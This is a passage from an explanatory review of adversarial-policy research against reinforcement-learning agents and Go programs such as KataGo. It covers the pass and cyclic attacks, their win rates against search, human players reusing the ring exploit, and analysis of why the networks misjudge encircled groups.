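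Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) found the same forgetting, but more severe, in *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They retrained the runner only on games against their own adversary. It then won more than 95% of games against that adversary, but only about 16% against a normal blocker. They suspected that the choice of practice games caused this, which is consistent with the better result Gleave and colleagues got from mixed practice.

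### More reliable attacks

The 86% in You Shall Not Pass comes from the best of five training runs, which differed only in their random starting point. Other teams have since rerun the method of Gleave and colleagues as a baseline for their own attacks, and got much lower figures:

| Experiment | Win rate with the 2019 method | Win rate with the new method |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues (2021) | about 50% | about 60% |
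| Zheng and colleagues (2023) | 59.6% | 83.9% |
| Jiang and colleagues (2025) | 51% | 85% |

Wu and colleagues averaged over eight runs and attributed the gap to the choice of starting points. On average, then, the 2019 method produces a blocker that wins only slightly more often than the normal one. The method is less reliable than the headline figure suggests, but the runner is no safer, because exploitability depends on the best opponent. *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2023) points out that an attacker can train several adversaries and keep the best. None of the new methods in the table exceeds 86%. They mainly improve the chance of finding a strong adversary without many attempts.

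Wu and colleagues did this by rewarding the adversary for disturbing the victim as well as for winning. They added a term to PPO's objective:

λ · ( change in the victim's next action − change in the victim's next observation )

The adversary gains most when a small change in its own behaviour causes a large change in the victim's. The weight λ varies over time and is higher when the victim's decision depends more on the adversary's position. To estimate these quantities, the attacker trains one network to predict the victim's next observation and another to imitate its policy. Using the victim's real network instead of the imitation made almost no difference, so keeping the network secret gave the victim little protection. The timing of λ mattered more, as the adversary won about 60% of games with the estimated λ, 50% with a constant one, and 40% with a random one.

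Wu and colleagues also attacked an agent that plays a simple version of Pong, where only four of the victim's 13 inputs depend on the adversary. The 2019 method won 90% of games, and theirs won 100%. These wins would count against the idea that the attack needs many dimensions only if they came from exploiting the victim. An adversary can also win at Pong by playing better, and the win rate does not show which happened.

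Their attack requires access to the victim's observations. The method of Zheng and colleagues requires less. It doesn't imitate the victim or need to know its weights or training reward. It improves exploration by giving the adversary, in addition to the reward for winning, a bonus for reaching situations that its earlier versions rarely visited. The training procedure adjusts the size of the bonus so that it doesn't distract from winning. In Kick and Defend, this raised the adversary's win rate from 47.0% to 57.0%.

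The most recent of the three attacks automates reward design. In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025) had the language model GPT-4o write four candidate reward functions, trained an adversary briefly with each, and asked the model to pick the best one. They then added the results to the prompt for the next round. The process took four rounds and 32 calls to the model. Next, they identified critical states, moments when a bad action would harm the victim most, and trained the adversary further with extra reward for influencing the victim at those moments.

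A separate test by Jiang and colleagues suggests that a victim can play well most of the time and still lose because of a few decisions. In You Shall Not Pass, the runner failed in 52% of games when left alone. Forcing it to act randomly at arbitrary moments raised the failure rate to 57%, while doing so equally often at critical moments raised it to 79%.

The full attack won 91% of games in Kick and Defend and 65% in Sumo Humans, compared with 68% and 37% for the 2019 method. It also beat an earlier attack that isn't limited to zero-sum games, from *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021). Like Wu and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues assume that the attacker can see what the victim observes. Other researchers have developed attacks that don't use a direct opponent, such as a 2025 attack that works through neutral third parties.

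A higher win rate is not always stronger evidence of the original weakness. The adversary of Zheng and colleagues gets up and intercepts the runner, as a blocker should. The sumo reward function that GPT-4o wrote rewards the adversary for standing upright, controlling the ring and unbalancing its opponent, so it may simply train a good wrestler. The 2019 adversary that lay on the ground is better evidence of the weakness, because it could hardly have won by playing well.

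### The skill of the victims

The main limitation of these experiments is that no victim was superhuman. The robots were state of the art when Bansal and colleagues trained them, but Gleave told Filan that the kickers were "not about to win the World Cup". Their record against a goalie that does nothing supports his assessment. Weaknesses of this kind could plausibly disappear with more training, or in an agent that has mastered its game.

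The robots also acted directly on the output of their policy networks, without looking ahead. Gleave suspected in 2020 that an attack would still work on the network of a Go program like DeepMind's AlphaGo if it played without search. He expected search to make an attack much harder, because the adversary would have to keep fooling the network even after the program had looked at the consequences of its mistake.

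## Experiments with Go programs

Unlike the robots, KataGo is superhuman and looks ahead before it moves. Wang, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues started their project after Dennis built a board position by hand that confused KataGo. They published a position of this kind in which Black can always win by following a simple rule. If White plays between two of Black's groups, Black connects those two, and otherwise Black connects any other two. When KataGo played both sides from this position, Black lost 40% of the time.

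KataGo might never let an opponent reach a hand-made position in a real game, so the team trained an opponent that had to start from an empty board and make legal moves.

### Victim-play

The team kept most of KataGo's training procedure but replaced self-play with "victim-play", in which the adversary plays against a frozen copy of KataGo. Training uses only the turns on which the adversary moved, so the adversary's network learns to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. The network starts from random weights and is small, using about a fiftieth of the computation that KataGo's 40-block network needs to evaluate a position.

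KataGo uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), with its own policy head predicting both players' moves. This makes sense when the opponent is a copy of itself, but an adversary that searched the same way would predict KataGo's moves as if KataGo played like the adversary. Adversarial MCTS (A-MCTS) therefore uses the victim's network to predict the move that each playout follows on the victim's turns. The adversary's own turns work as in ordinary search, using the adversary's network. The value averages include only finished games and positions where the adversary is to move, which are the positions its network trained on.

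Wang and colleagues tried three ways of predicting the victim's move:

- A-MCTS-S samples a move from the victim's policy head. This is a good model of a victim that plays without search, but it underestimates one that searches.
- A-MCTS-S++ also averages the policy head's output over rotated and reflected copies of the board, as KataGo does when it chooses a real move. This can make each prediction eight times as expensive.
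- A-MCTS-R runs the victim's full search every time the victim would move. It is the most accurate, but it multiplies the adversary's costs by the victim's number of visits. For an adversary with 600 visits and a victim with 4,096, that comes to roughly 2.5 million evaluations per move.

The researchers trained the adversary using A-MCTS-S with 600 visits. In most of the results below, the adversary therefore chooses its moves as if KataGo did not search, although KataGo does.

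As in the robot games, an untrained adversary loses too often to learn much from a reward for winning. KataGo's training code helps because it also trains the network to predict details such as which player will own each point at the end, and the network can learn this from lost games. The team also gave the adversary a curriculum of gradually stronger victims, using checkpoints, the networks KataGo's developers have released from throughout its training. The longer of the two curricula began with checkpoint 39, a small early network, and continued through ten later ones, all playing without search. The adversary moved on to the next checkpoint when it was winning more than half its games. After it reached checkpoint 505, the strongest reliably rated network at the time, the victim's search increased to 2 visits, then 4, then 8, and eventually 131,072. For these stages, the adversary had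 to win 75% of its games before moving on.

### The pass attack

The first adversary trained only against victims playing without search, from checkpoint 127 to checkpoint 505. It then won 1,047 of 1,048 games (99.9%) against checkpoint 505 playing without search. Training the adversary took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100, a data-centre graphics processor. Training KataGo took at least 15,881 such days, so the attack used about 0.13% as much compute.

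The adversary secures one corner and lets KataGo take the rest of the board. It also places a few stones inside KataGo's area, where any human player would consider them dead. KataGo then passes far too early, before its surrounding groups are pass-alive. Under Tromp-Taylor scoring, the stray stones therefore stay on the board and KataGo gets no points for the territory around them, while the adversary's corner counts in full. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games, by an average of 86 points, and won the three in which it did not pass.

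Much simpler opponents also won some games. A script that played random moves along the outermost available edge of the board won 45% of its games when KataGo played Black without search. Checkpoint 127 without search lost every game to this script and to one that played completely at random. Against checkpoint 505, the scripts won mostly because of komi, the 6.5 points White gets for moving second, and almost never won as Black. The trained adversary won with both colours, often by more than 50 points.

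A small amount of search stopped the pass attack. Using 200 visits, the adversary won every game against KataGo playing without search, but only 15% when KataGo had 8 visits. Switching the adversary to A-MCTS-R raised its win rate at 8 KataGo visits to 88%, but the rate fell to 8% at 16 visits, and the attack no longer worked at 32.

Some Go players objected that the adversary was winning on a technicality of the scoring rule. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) made the same objection in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* Players normally apply this rule only after capturing the dead stones, and by that standard KataGo had won.

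Wang and colleagues reply that they had configured KataGo to use the rules it lost under, and that it had trained with those rules. They had turned off optional features that make KataGo pass earlier to suit human opponents. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) adds that KataGo has no built-in notion of how humans play, so the attack fails under human scoring largely by luck.

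KataGo failed at the task it was set, and arguing that it would have won anyway does not change that. But the failure is weak evidence about how well it handles fighting and territory. David Wu, KataGo's main developer, estimated that games under these rules made up a few per cent of its training data, or perhaps 10% to 20% including close variants. The network may simply have learned this scoring method poorly.

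The team then removed the weakness by hand, changing KataGo's code so that it could pass only when it had no legal moves left outside its own pass-alive territory. The patched program was slightly weaker than the original, winning 456 of 1,000 games against it without search and 461 of 1,000 with 2,048 visits. The pass adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against the patched program.

The patch also created a new weakness. In a standoff known as seki, whoever plays first loses stones, so the right move is to pass, but the patch often prevents the program from passing. Another adversary, trained from the weights of an early KataGo network, learned to beat the patched program by setting up these standoffs, but it lost to the unpatched program.

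### The cyclic attack

When the team repeated the original attack against the patched program, using the longer curriculum, the adversary found a way to win that does not depend on scoring conventions. It gets KataGo to build a ring of connected stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring from the outside and captures it. The ring's stones come off the board, so a human referee would also award the adversary the game. Human players have since learned to use this attack.

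The adversary began using rings only partway through training. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, examined games from different stages and could find no consistent strategy in the early wins. After about 220 million training steps, the adversary was steering KataGo into building one very large group with few liberties, next to many single stones that KataGo could capture immediately. KataGo often lost the whole group by filling one of the group's last two liberties to connect it to another group. This worked against KataGo without search but almost never against KataGo with 4,096 visits of search. Rings became the usual method at around 270 million steps, and the adversary began to win consistently against search only after nearly 500 million. It needs space for rings and builds them only on boards of at least 12×12.

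Training the final version took 2,223 V100 days, or 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It used about a million games, less than 2% of KataGo's 56.6 million, but games late in the curriculum required a lot of computation because KataGo was searching so much. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computation, won 94% of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits, and one trained with 4.7% won 65%.

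### One game, move by move

In a typical game that Pelrine analysed, KataGo plays Black with 1,600 visits and the adversary plays White. The adversary opens so poorly that KataGo estimates its own chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. A strong human in Black's position would also have a large advantage.

At move 20, White starts building a small square group in one quarter of the board. By ordinary standards this group is dead. Elsewhere White mostly plays on the second and third lines from the edge, which leaves the centre to Black. Wang and colleagues suspect that this helps White later, because Black is so strong in the centre that KataGo doesn't respond to several of White's moves there.

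Starting at move 74, White uses its "dead" stones to help surround Black's stones in the top left, which have joined into a ring. The encirclement takes more than 100 moves. Black could still save the ring and win by a huge margin with a straightforward move, one that Pelrine thought even someone who had been playing for a few months might find. KataGo doesn't play it, and White's move 189 makes escape impossible. The game continues for another 109 moves, but Black can't make up the loss.

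The adversary gives up most of the board to set this trap, so its games are rarely close. *Cyclic attack*, a page of sample games on the project's website, includes ten against the patched program with 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight by 47.5 to 133.5 points and lost two, by 155.5 and 231.5 points.

### How much search protects KataGo

The adversary used 600 visits per move in all of these matches:

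| KataGo's visits per move | Version of KataGo | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| No search | Original | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Original | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Original | 50 | 72% |

The results against the original program show that the adversary wasn't exploiting a side effect of the patch. At ten million visits, KataGo examined more than 16,000 times as many positions as the adversary. A single move at that setting takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

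The last two win rates come from only 50 games each, so their 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 69% to 91% and 58% to 84%. The difference between them could be due to chance, but the fall from 97.3% is clear. The team also split the ten million visits across 1,024 parallel threads, which tends to weaken a search compared with running the same number of visits on fewer threads.

The adversary's win rate could fall as KataGo searches more even if search doesn't help KataGo judge rings correctly. The adversary predicts the moves of a KataGo that doesn't search, so its predictions get worse as KataGo searches more. KataGo might also build fewer rings when it searches more, without being any better at defending them.

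To separate these explanations, the team took ten games that KataGo, playing with 1,600 visits, had lost to an earlier version of the adversary. They found the last position in each game from which KataGo could still have won and had it search that position again with more visits. It chose a winning move in two of the ten positions at 5,000 visits, five at 50,000, seven at 250,000 and eight at 500,000. More search therefore improves KataGo's decisions in these positions.

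The adversary had learned to set deeper traps by the end of its training. The team compared 25 wins against KataGo with low search to 25 wins by the final adversary against KataGo with ten million visits. On average, KataGo's last chance to save the game came 6.4 moves before the capture in the first set and 8.4 moves before it in the second. The earlier the decisive mistake, the further ahead KataGo has to look to see its consequences. The team also gave KataGo a billion visits in each of five positions from games it had lost with a million visits, and it still chose a losing move every time.

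KataGo's search evaluates the positions it reaches with the same network that misjudged the ring of stones. If the network rates the ring as safe in nearly all of those positions, extra visits mostly repeat the error until the search gets close to the capture. Gleave had expected search to be a much bigger obstacle to the attack, but the network keeps misjudging the ring, often for dozens of moves.

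An attacker could probably achieve higher win rates than those in the table. In 50 games against KataGo with a million visits, the adversary lost nine, and in five of those it had reached a winning position before making a mistake. The team replayed those five decisions using A-MCTS-R, which accounts for KataGo's search. The adversary found the right move in all five, although the number of KataGo visits it had to simulate ranged from 10 to 100,000. Winning those five games would have raised its win rate from 82% to 92%. Giving the adversary more than 600 visits of its own did not help.

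Search thus makes the attack more expensive and less reliable, but no practical amount of it would have made this version of KataGo safe.

### Why the adversary loses to beginners

The cyclic adversary beats KataGo despite being the weaker Go player, as its beginner's rank and its losses to a novice show. The novice, a member of the team, beat it by 36.5 points as Black and by 65.5 points as White. The novice also beat the pass adversary overwhelmingly.

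These games were somewhat unfair to the adversary because it predicted its human opponents' moves with KataGo's network. Wang and colleagues doubt that an accurate model of the humans would have made much difference, since their adversaries often fail to transfer even between KataGo checkpoints. By the end of its training, the pass adversary beat checkpoint 505 almost every time but won only about 22% of games against the weaker checkpoint 127.

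Similarly, the cyclic adversary became less successful against checkpoint 39 as it got better at beating stronger networks. Pelrine's games suggest that this is because checkpoint 39 often makes unnecessary defensive moves when it is far ahead, and some of them happen to save the group under attack. Human beginners play like this too, because they can't tell when a defence is necessary, so a weak player can survive the attack without understanding it.

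### Approximate best responses to AlphaZero

Around the same time, a team from DeepMind and the University of Alberta attacked a replica of AlphaZero in *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022). They wanted a general way to estimate how exploitable an agent is, including in games with hidden information such as poker. Their method trains an approximate best response, an AlphaZero-style opponent whose search uses the victim's policy whenever the victim would move. In poker, the search also uses the victim's past actions to work out how likely each possible hand is. Go has no hidden information, so the method closely resembles A-MCTS there.

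The lower bound from such an opponent could be far below the true value. Timbers and colleagues checked this in games where the exact value is known. Against players that choose actions at random, their method achieved at least 95% of the best possible result in several small games. In heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes, it achieved 90%, while an earlier method designed for poker achieved about 65%. However, random players are easy to exploit, so these results don't show how close the bound is for a program like AlphaZero.

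In Go, the DeepMind team's opponent won 90% of games when AlphaZero played without search and 65% when AlphaZero had 800 visits, according to Wang and colleagues. The victim's strength is hard to judge because it was a proprietary replica of AlphaZero with no published games against humans or KataGo. By comparing it with other programs, Wang and colleagues estimated that its strength was between that of the top 300 human players and slightly superhuman. They chose KataGo for their own attack partly because it is public and clearly superhuman. They also varied the victim's network during training, whereas the DeepMind team's curriculum varied only its search, and they patched KataGo after the first attack to force the adversary to find another. Given these differences, the lower win rate at 800 visits does not mean that AlphaZero is more robust than KataGo.

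Gleave and colleagues consider the two successes strong evidence that the AlphaZero approach is intrinsically vulnerable. Success against two separate programs makes it unlikely that the problem is specific to KataGo. But both programs combine self-play, a neural network and tree search, so we can't tell from the comparison which of these is responsible.

### Adding stones to a position

Lan and colleagues tested Go programs without training an opponent. They took positions from recorded games, added one or two stones that should make no difference, and checked whether the program's next move became a blunder.

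KataGo, run with 800 visits, served as the examiner that judged whether an added stone should make no difference. A stone was meaningless if it changed the estimated chance of winning by no more than 10 percentage points compared with passing. In the main experiments, the stones also had to lie inside one player's territory, where humans can more easily see that they are useless. The attack succeeded if the program chose a good move in the original position but, with the stones added, chose one that lowered the estimated chance of winning by at least 50 percentage points. Because the extra stones might also mislead the examiner, it was given the best move from the original position as a hint.

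One test used 19 games that AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, had played against itself. Adding two stones could make KataGo blunder in every game when it used up to 25 visits. At 50 visits the figure was 68%, or 21% with only one added stone. Three amateur players reviewed 100 examples from across the experiments and quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them. They could recognise all of the blunders made without search, but only 70% of those made with it.

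Wang and colleagues object that this attack is unrealistic. KataGo's network takes the recent moves as input along with the board, and the altered record makes it look as though KataGo has just chosen to play a pointless stone. An attacker who could control KataGo's moves could make it resign. The order of moves accounts for part of the effect. When Lan and colleagues averaged the network's output over two versions of the move history, the success rate without search fell from 84% to 58% for one stone, and from 100% to 89% for two.

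They also acknowledge that they had no way to steer a game into the positions they found, which Wang's adversary learned to do. Their success rates don't mean that a random pair of stones would usually make KataGo blunder, because each game offered an average of about 600,000 altered positions to search, and a single blunder among them counted as a success.

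## People using the Go attack, and its transfer to other programs

People can carry out the cyclic attack themselves. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team, learned it by studying the adversary's games and then beat several strong programs without software help during play. He is a strong amateur, ranked one level below the top amateur ranking according to the Financial Times.

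### Pelrine's games

Most of Pelrine's published games are against JBXKata005, a customised KataGo that somebody outside the team ran on KGS, a public Go server. It was the strongest program available there at the time, and he won 14 of 15 games. In the other game, he captured the ring as planned, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win, according to the *Human games* page of FAR AI, the research organisation behind much of the project. The 95% confidence interval for his win rate is wide, from about 68% to almost 100%, because there were so few games.

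Pelrine also gave the program head starts of three, five and nine stones, and won every time. With a nine-stone head start, the program has nine stones on the board before Pelrine plays his first. FAR AI estimates that a top human player with this advantage would win virtually every game against any opponent, human or machine.

Pelrine copies the adversary by luring the program into forming a ring around a small inner group. He also has to hold enough of the rest of the board for capturing the ring to decide the game.

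In one game, KataGo used 100,000 visits and a network that David Wu had trained for a tournament. That network should be at least as strong as checkpoint 505. Pelrine had his inner group in place by move 36. By move 95 he had reached a position where closing the ring was KataGo's best move, so KataGo's mistake was failing to defend the ring afterwards rather than building it. Pelrine had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210.

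Pelrine also beat Leela Zero, an open-source program in the style of AlphaZero, at 100,000 visits. At one point he passed up a safe connecting move to try for the encirclement. Leela Zero could still have saved its ring by capturing one of the groups around it, but it didn't. In the nine-stone game, his encirclement had so many gaps at move 141 that the program could easily have survived, and leaving them would have been reckless against a strong human.

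FAR AI doesn't state how many games Pelrine played at 100,000 visits, so his wins at that setting don't give a win rate. He won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits.

In an interview relayed by Mezha.Media, Pelrine said the attack was "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn. A user in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* (2023) mentioned that a middling amateur (5-kyu) had reported success with it two months earlier. The same user guessed that the KataGo programs on KGS did not yet have the newer networks, which KataGo's developers had begun training on ring positions in December 2022. If so, Pelrine's 14 wins were against a program without that protection. In March 2024 he also beat a December 2023 network, but it was playing without search. The attack requires more precision as the program searches more, and people find that precision hard to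 learn, according to FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go*.

### The adversary against unfamiliar programs

Wang and colleagues also ran their adversary against two programs it had never trained against, Leela Zero and Facebook's ELF OpenGo. Leela Zero used up to 40,000 visits per move and ELF OpenGo used 80,000 playouts. At these settings, both programs usually beat checkpoint 505 playing with 128 visits. The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). The difference between the two rates could easily be due to chance.

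These rates are low, but a beginner should win practically nothing. In the Elo rating system, an expected win rate of w corresponds to a rating gap of

400 · log₁₀((1 − w) / w)

For w = 0.035 the gap is 576 points. If ELF OpenGo were only as strong as the top-ranked human at the time, who was rated 3,845, the adversary's five wins would imply a rating of about 3,270. That is well within the range of the world's top 500 players, yet the adversary ranked as a beginner on KGS. It won by capturing rings, so the two programs share the weakness, even though the adversary rarely exploited it in ELF OpenGo.

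Pelrine did much better against Leela Zero than the adversary did, although Leela Zero searched less in his nine-game series. One likely reason is that the adversary's search uses KataGo's network to predict its opponent's replies, and Leela Zero often replies differently. A member of the team said online that modelling the other programs accurately would have taken a lot of extra programming and might not have helped.

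The adversary's network is also specialised, as its poor results against some other KataGo checkpoints showed. When Leela Zero departs from the usual course of a game, the adversary's next move may no longer serve the attack. Pelrine knows what the ring is for, so he can adapt to his opponent's moves and find another way to close the encirclement. He is also far better at the ordinary fighting this requires. The experiments don't separate these explanations.

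Wu expects that an adversary trained directly against Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo would win consistently. If so, the win rates are low mostly because the adversary wasn't trained against those programs, and they are not evidence that the programs are safer than KataGo.

Pelrine did not need access to the programs' weights or their networks' outputs. Wang and colleagues conclude that an attacker could develop an attack on an open-source program and then use it against a closed one.

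### Full wins and misjudged positions

Some people have used the attack to win whole games against other programs. Others have only set up a board with a ring of stones on it and checked whether the program misjudges who is winning. A position that the program misjudges may never arise in a real game.

| Program | Full wins by people | Full wins by the adversary | Misjudged test positions |
|---|---|---|---|
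| KataGo | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leela Zero | Yes | 6.1% of games | Yes |
| ELF OpenGo | Yes | 3.5% of games | Yes |
| FineArt | Yes | – | Yes |
| Sai | Yes | – | – |
| Golaxy | – | – | Yes |
| MiniGo | – | – | Yes |

A dash means that there is no reported result, so it doesn't count in the program's favour.

Wang and colleagues report the wins against FineArt, a closed program from the Chinese company Tencent, and against Sai, but don't give the number of games or the search settings. Wu checked Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo by hand and found that all three "very massively misevaluate" rings. The evidence for Golaxy, another strong Chinese program, is a Bilibili video that shows both it and FineArt misjudging rings. The person who posted the video also appears to have beaten several versions of KataGo after giving them nine stones.

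FAR AI reports that the original attack also works on a Go program it built with a vision transformer, a different type of network from KataGo's.

### Ke Jie on playing the fool

In August 2026 Ke Jie, a Chinese professional with eight world titles, said on a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by pretending to be stupid. *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (三言财经, 2026) reports his explanation that researchers had used very weak programs to attack strong ones, and people then found they could do the same. They play messy moves, and the program follows along and slowly loses, even with a nine-stone head start. Ke called this exploiting a bug, not winning through real strength. He added that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo, which defeated him 3–0 in 2017, if he had known about it then.

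His account fits the published work, including the detail about the nine stones. But he named no program version and described no game of his own, so his remarks add little independent evidence. Nobody has tested his claim about AlphaGo, which DeepMind retired after the 2017 match.

"Playing the fool" is also a misleading description of the method. Pelrine's moves may look foolish, but he is following a definite plan and has to read the fighting accurately to complete it. Scripts that played random or nearly random moves stopped working once KataGo searched even a little.

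### What public games can show

Human opponents had found weaknesses in other game-playing programs before the attack on KataGo. In April 2019 OpenAI let the public play Dota 2 against OpenAI Five for a few days. The program won 99.4% of more than 7,000 competitive games, but players found exploits. In January 2019 the professional Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa, beat DeepMind's AlphaStar in a live game of StarCraft II, after losing 5–0 to earlier versions. He kept flying a few units into AlphaStar's base and withdrawing them. The program repeatedly turned its army around to chase them, which gave him time to build a stronger force.

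A single complete game can prove that a human can exploit a weakness through legal play. Public games are much weaker evidence of how often an exploit works, because people tend to publish their wins and may not record their failures or the program's settings. Wang and colleagues add that players on KGS concentrate less than in tournaments and may secretly use a program. They can also play the same bot repeatedly, adjusting their strategy while the bot stays the same, which is a manual version of training an adversary. Pelrine's 15 games are better evidence than most because FAR AI gives the full count and the team did not run the program.

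The lack of a known exploit is weak evidence that a system is safe. Go players had played against KataGo and learned from it since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited either of its weaknesses before their adversarial policies did.

### Shin Jin-seo's match

Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo in July 2026 with a head start of two extra stones, so his win is not clear evidence that he used the attack. The stones were worth a lead of about 18.5 points, as 观察者网 reported. He resigned the first game after 245 moves, according to 이's *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (2026), then won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. In the third game, KataGo therefore recovered only about seven points of his starting lead.

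Other conditions also favoured Shin. He had five hours per game, while KataGo, already limited to 20 seconds per move, could not calculate during his turns, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). In an August 2026 interview with Lantz in *go lives*, the Go teacher Nate Morse said the organisers had also turned down the settings that make KataGo play more aggressively when it gives a handicap.

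Morse said the adversarial strategy was "not at all part of how Shin Jinseo won". He thought the best-known forms of the attack would no longer work because KataGo had trained on those positions. Reports of the games support his account of how Shin won. Shin planned to keep his lead by avoiding fights and simplifying the board. In the third game the players mostly competed for territory, and Shin built a large area from the top to the centre.

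In the second game, Shin chose a long, complicated opening sequence known as the Flying Dagger, which filled much of a corner and left KataGo less room to catch up. In 2023 a member of Wang's team had listed this sequence among the known weaknesses of Go programs, but added that developers had since introduced countermeasures. Morse says Shin succeeded with it because he had memorised the right answers by studying KataGo. He thinks KataGo entered the sequence because it misjudged how hard it would be for a human. Shin's knowledge of KataGo thus helped him play the sequence correctly, and he did not need the program to overlook the capture of a large group.

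KataGo's strange approach to a corner on move 3 may have helped it in the first game. As Morse recalls Shin's account, Shin took the move as a sign that KataGo was trying to exploit him. He played too defensively, then overcompensated by starting a fight in the centre.

Shin said afterwards that he had played his own Go instead of imitating AI (이데일리, *"AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서*, 2026), and that he had narrowed the gap with AI, not beaten it (부산일보, *신진서 "AI를 이긴 것이 아니라… 격차를 줄였다는 확신"*, 2026). Shin, the world's best player, received two stones from KataGo and won narrowly, while an amateur using the cyclic attack gave a KataGo program nine stones and won. The versions and settings differed, but not by nearly enough to explain an eleven-stone difference.

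### Are these programs superhuman?

Pelrine's wins started an argument over whether the strongest Go programs should be called "superhuman". The online post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that they shouldn't, because strong amateurs can now beat them. Its author changed the original title, "Go has been un-solved", after readers objected that Go was never solved, since a solved game is one whose outcome under perfect play is known.

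One commenter argued that the humans were only carrying out a strategy that a computer had found with a great deal of computation. The author replied that chess players prepare with computers too, and that if a computer found the refutation of an opening Magnus Carlsen likes, the player who learned and used it would still be the one who won the game.

The critic then imagined someone searching for Carlsen's weaknesses by playing millions of games against a perfect simulation of him. Whoever memorised the result could hardly take full credit for beating him. The author doubted that a generally weak player could exploit any flaws the search found, and thought that only another very strong player could. Nobody can run this experiment, but unlike a frozen program, Carlsen could change his play after the first loss.

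The case for calling KataGo superhuman rests on its results in ordinary play. Wang and colleagues anchor their rating estimates to ELF OpenGo, which won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players. They assume that ELF OpenGo would beat the best human at least 90% of the time, but acknowledge that 20 straight wins establish a rate of only about 83% with 95% confidence, and only against players of that level. Shin's match is more direct evidence, because the top-ranked human lost one game in three to KataGo even with two extra stones and restrictions on the program.

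Morse calls KataGo "100% superhuman" and believes that a perfect player would gain less than 14 points on it, about the value of one full stone. But he assumes that this player doesn't know KataGo's weaknesses. Exploitability is how much an opponent can gain by knowing them, and Pelrine gained far more than 14 points.

FAR AI's *Beyond the Board* describes the programs as "supposedly superhuman" in one sentence and "far superhuman" in the next. The two sides mostly agree about what happened but use "superhuman" differently. Wang and colleagues judge a program by how it does against people playing normal Go, and KataGo is superhuman by that test. The post's test is whether any human can beat the program reliably, and the one Pelrine played on KGS failed it. The post's title therefore doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues' results.

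## Why Go networks misjudge the attacked positions

When KataGo loses to the cyclic attack, its value head usually estimates KataGo's chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. Wang and colleagues compared both players' predictions turn by turn and found that this estimate then collapses, often only one move before the adversary captures the ring.

The cross-entropy −ln p measures KataGo's error, where p is the probability it gave to the side that went on to win. An even estimate gives an error of 0.69, while 99% confidence of winning a game it lost gives 4.6. In games that KataGo lost while using 4,096 visits per move, its average error stayed above the usual level for self-play until about 40 to 50 moves before the end. In one game, KataGo's estimate swung back and forth between moves 248 and 272, during a fight over a single stone that each side could recapture in turn. The adversary's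 estimates changed much more slowly and were less confident.

### Breaking the ring

To find out whether the ring itself causes the error, Wang and colleagues made three pairs of nearly identical positions, one with a complete ring and one without. They broke the ring by swapping the colour of one stone or of two adjacent stones, or by moving a stone one point over. They chose changes that did not affect the best move, which player was ahead, or whether any group was alive or dead. They built the first pair by hand, took the second from a human game against KataGo, and adapted the third from a game the adversary played. The ring was dead in the first two pairs and alive in the third.

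For the first two pairs, many KataGo checkpoints evaluated the two boards very differently. In the pair from the human game, swapping the stone changes the true score by at most one point. This is strong evidence that the ring shape causes the misjudgement, because so little else differs between the boards.

The team then compared the network's activations on the two boards. Each layer of the KataGo network they attacked has 256 channels, each a 19×19 grid with one number per board point. At layer 26, two or three channels differed across the whole board, most clearly the two labelled M4 and K15. Earlier layers showed no comparable difference. M4 and K15 stood out in all three pairs, though less clearly in the one where the ring was alive. As a control, the team used a fourth pair in which the ring was already broken on both boards, and the two channels looked normal.

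Another comparison, between the attacked network and eight other KataGo checkpoints, kept the position fixed. The two most recent checkpoints, which had trained on ring positions, differed from the attacked network far more than the other six did, especially from about layer 21 onwards. At layer 26, M4 and K15 again changed the most.

These two channels therefore respond to rings, and training on rings changes them, but this doesn't show that they cause the error. Wang and colleagues point out that the networks already diverge before layer 26, so M4 and K15 may only be where an earlier mistake shows up most clearly. A direct test would be to overwrite the two channels with their values from the broken-ring board and see whether KataGo's evaluation changes. The team mentions targeted interventions only as possible later work.

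The comparison also doesn't show what the channels compute. If they only detected rings, they should respond just as strongly when the ring is alive. Their weaker response to living rings would make more sense if they carried something like an estimate of the group's safety, which the ring inflates less when the group really is safe. Even so, this analysis is more specific than the earlier analysis of the robot victims, which found unusual activations but did not trace them to a feature of the opponent's behaviour.

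### Counting liberties around a ring

David Wu thinks KataGo's network counts some liberties more than once. The network was convolutional at the time, so each layer updated every point on the board using only that point and the eight around it, and information traveled one point per layer. To judge whether a large group was in danger, the network had to relay information about liberties from stone to stone over dozens of layers.

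Wu suggests that each stone in effect adds its own liberties to the number reported from one side and passes the total on to the other. If a stone's eastern neighbour reports three liberties and the stone has one of its own, it reports four to the west. In symbols, the message from stone i to its neighbour j is

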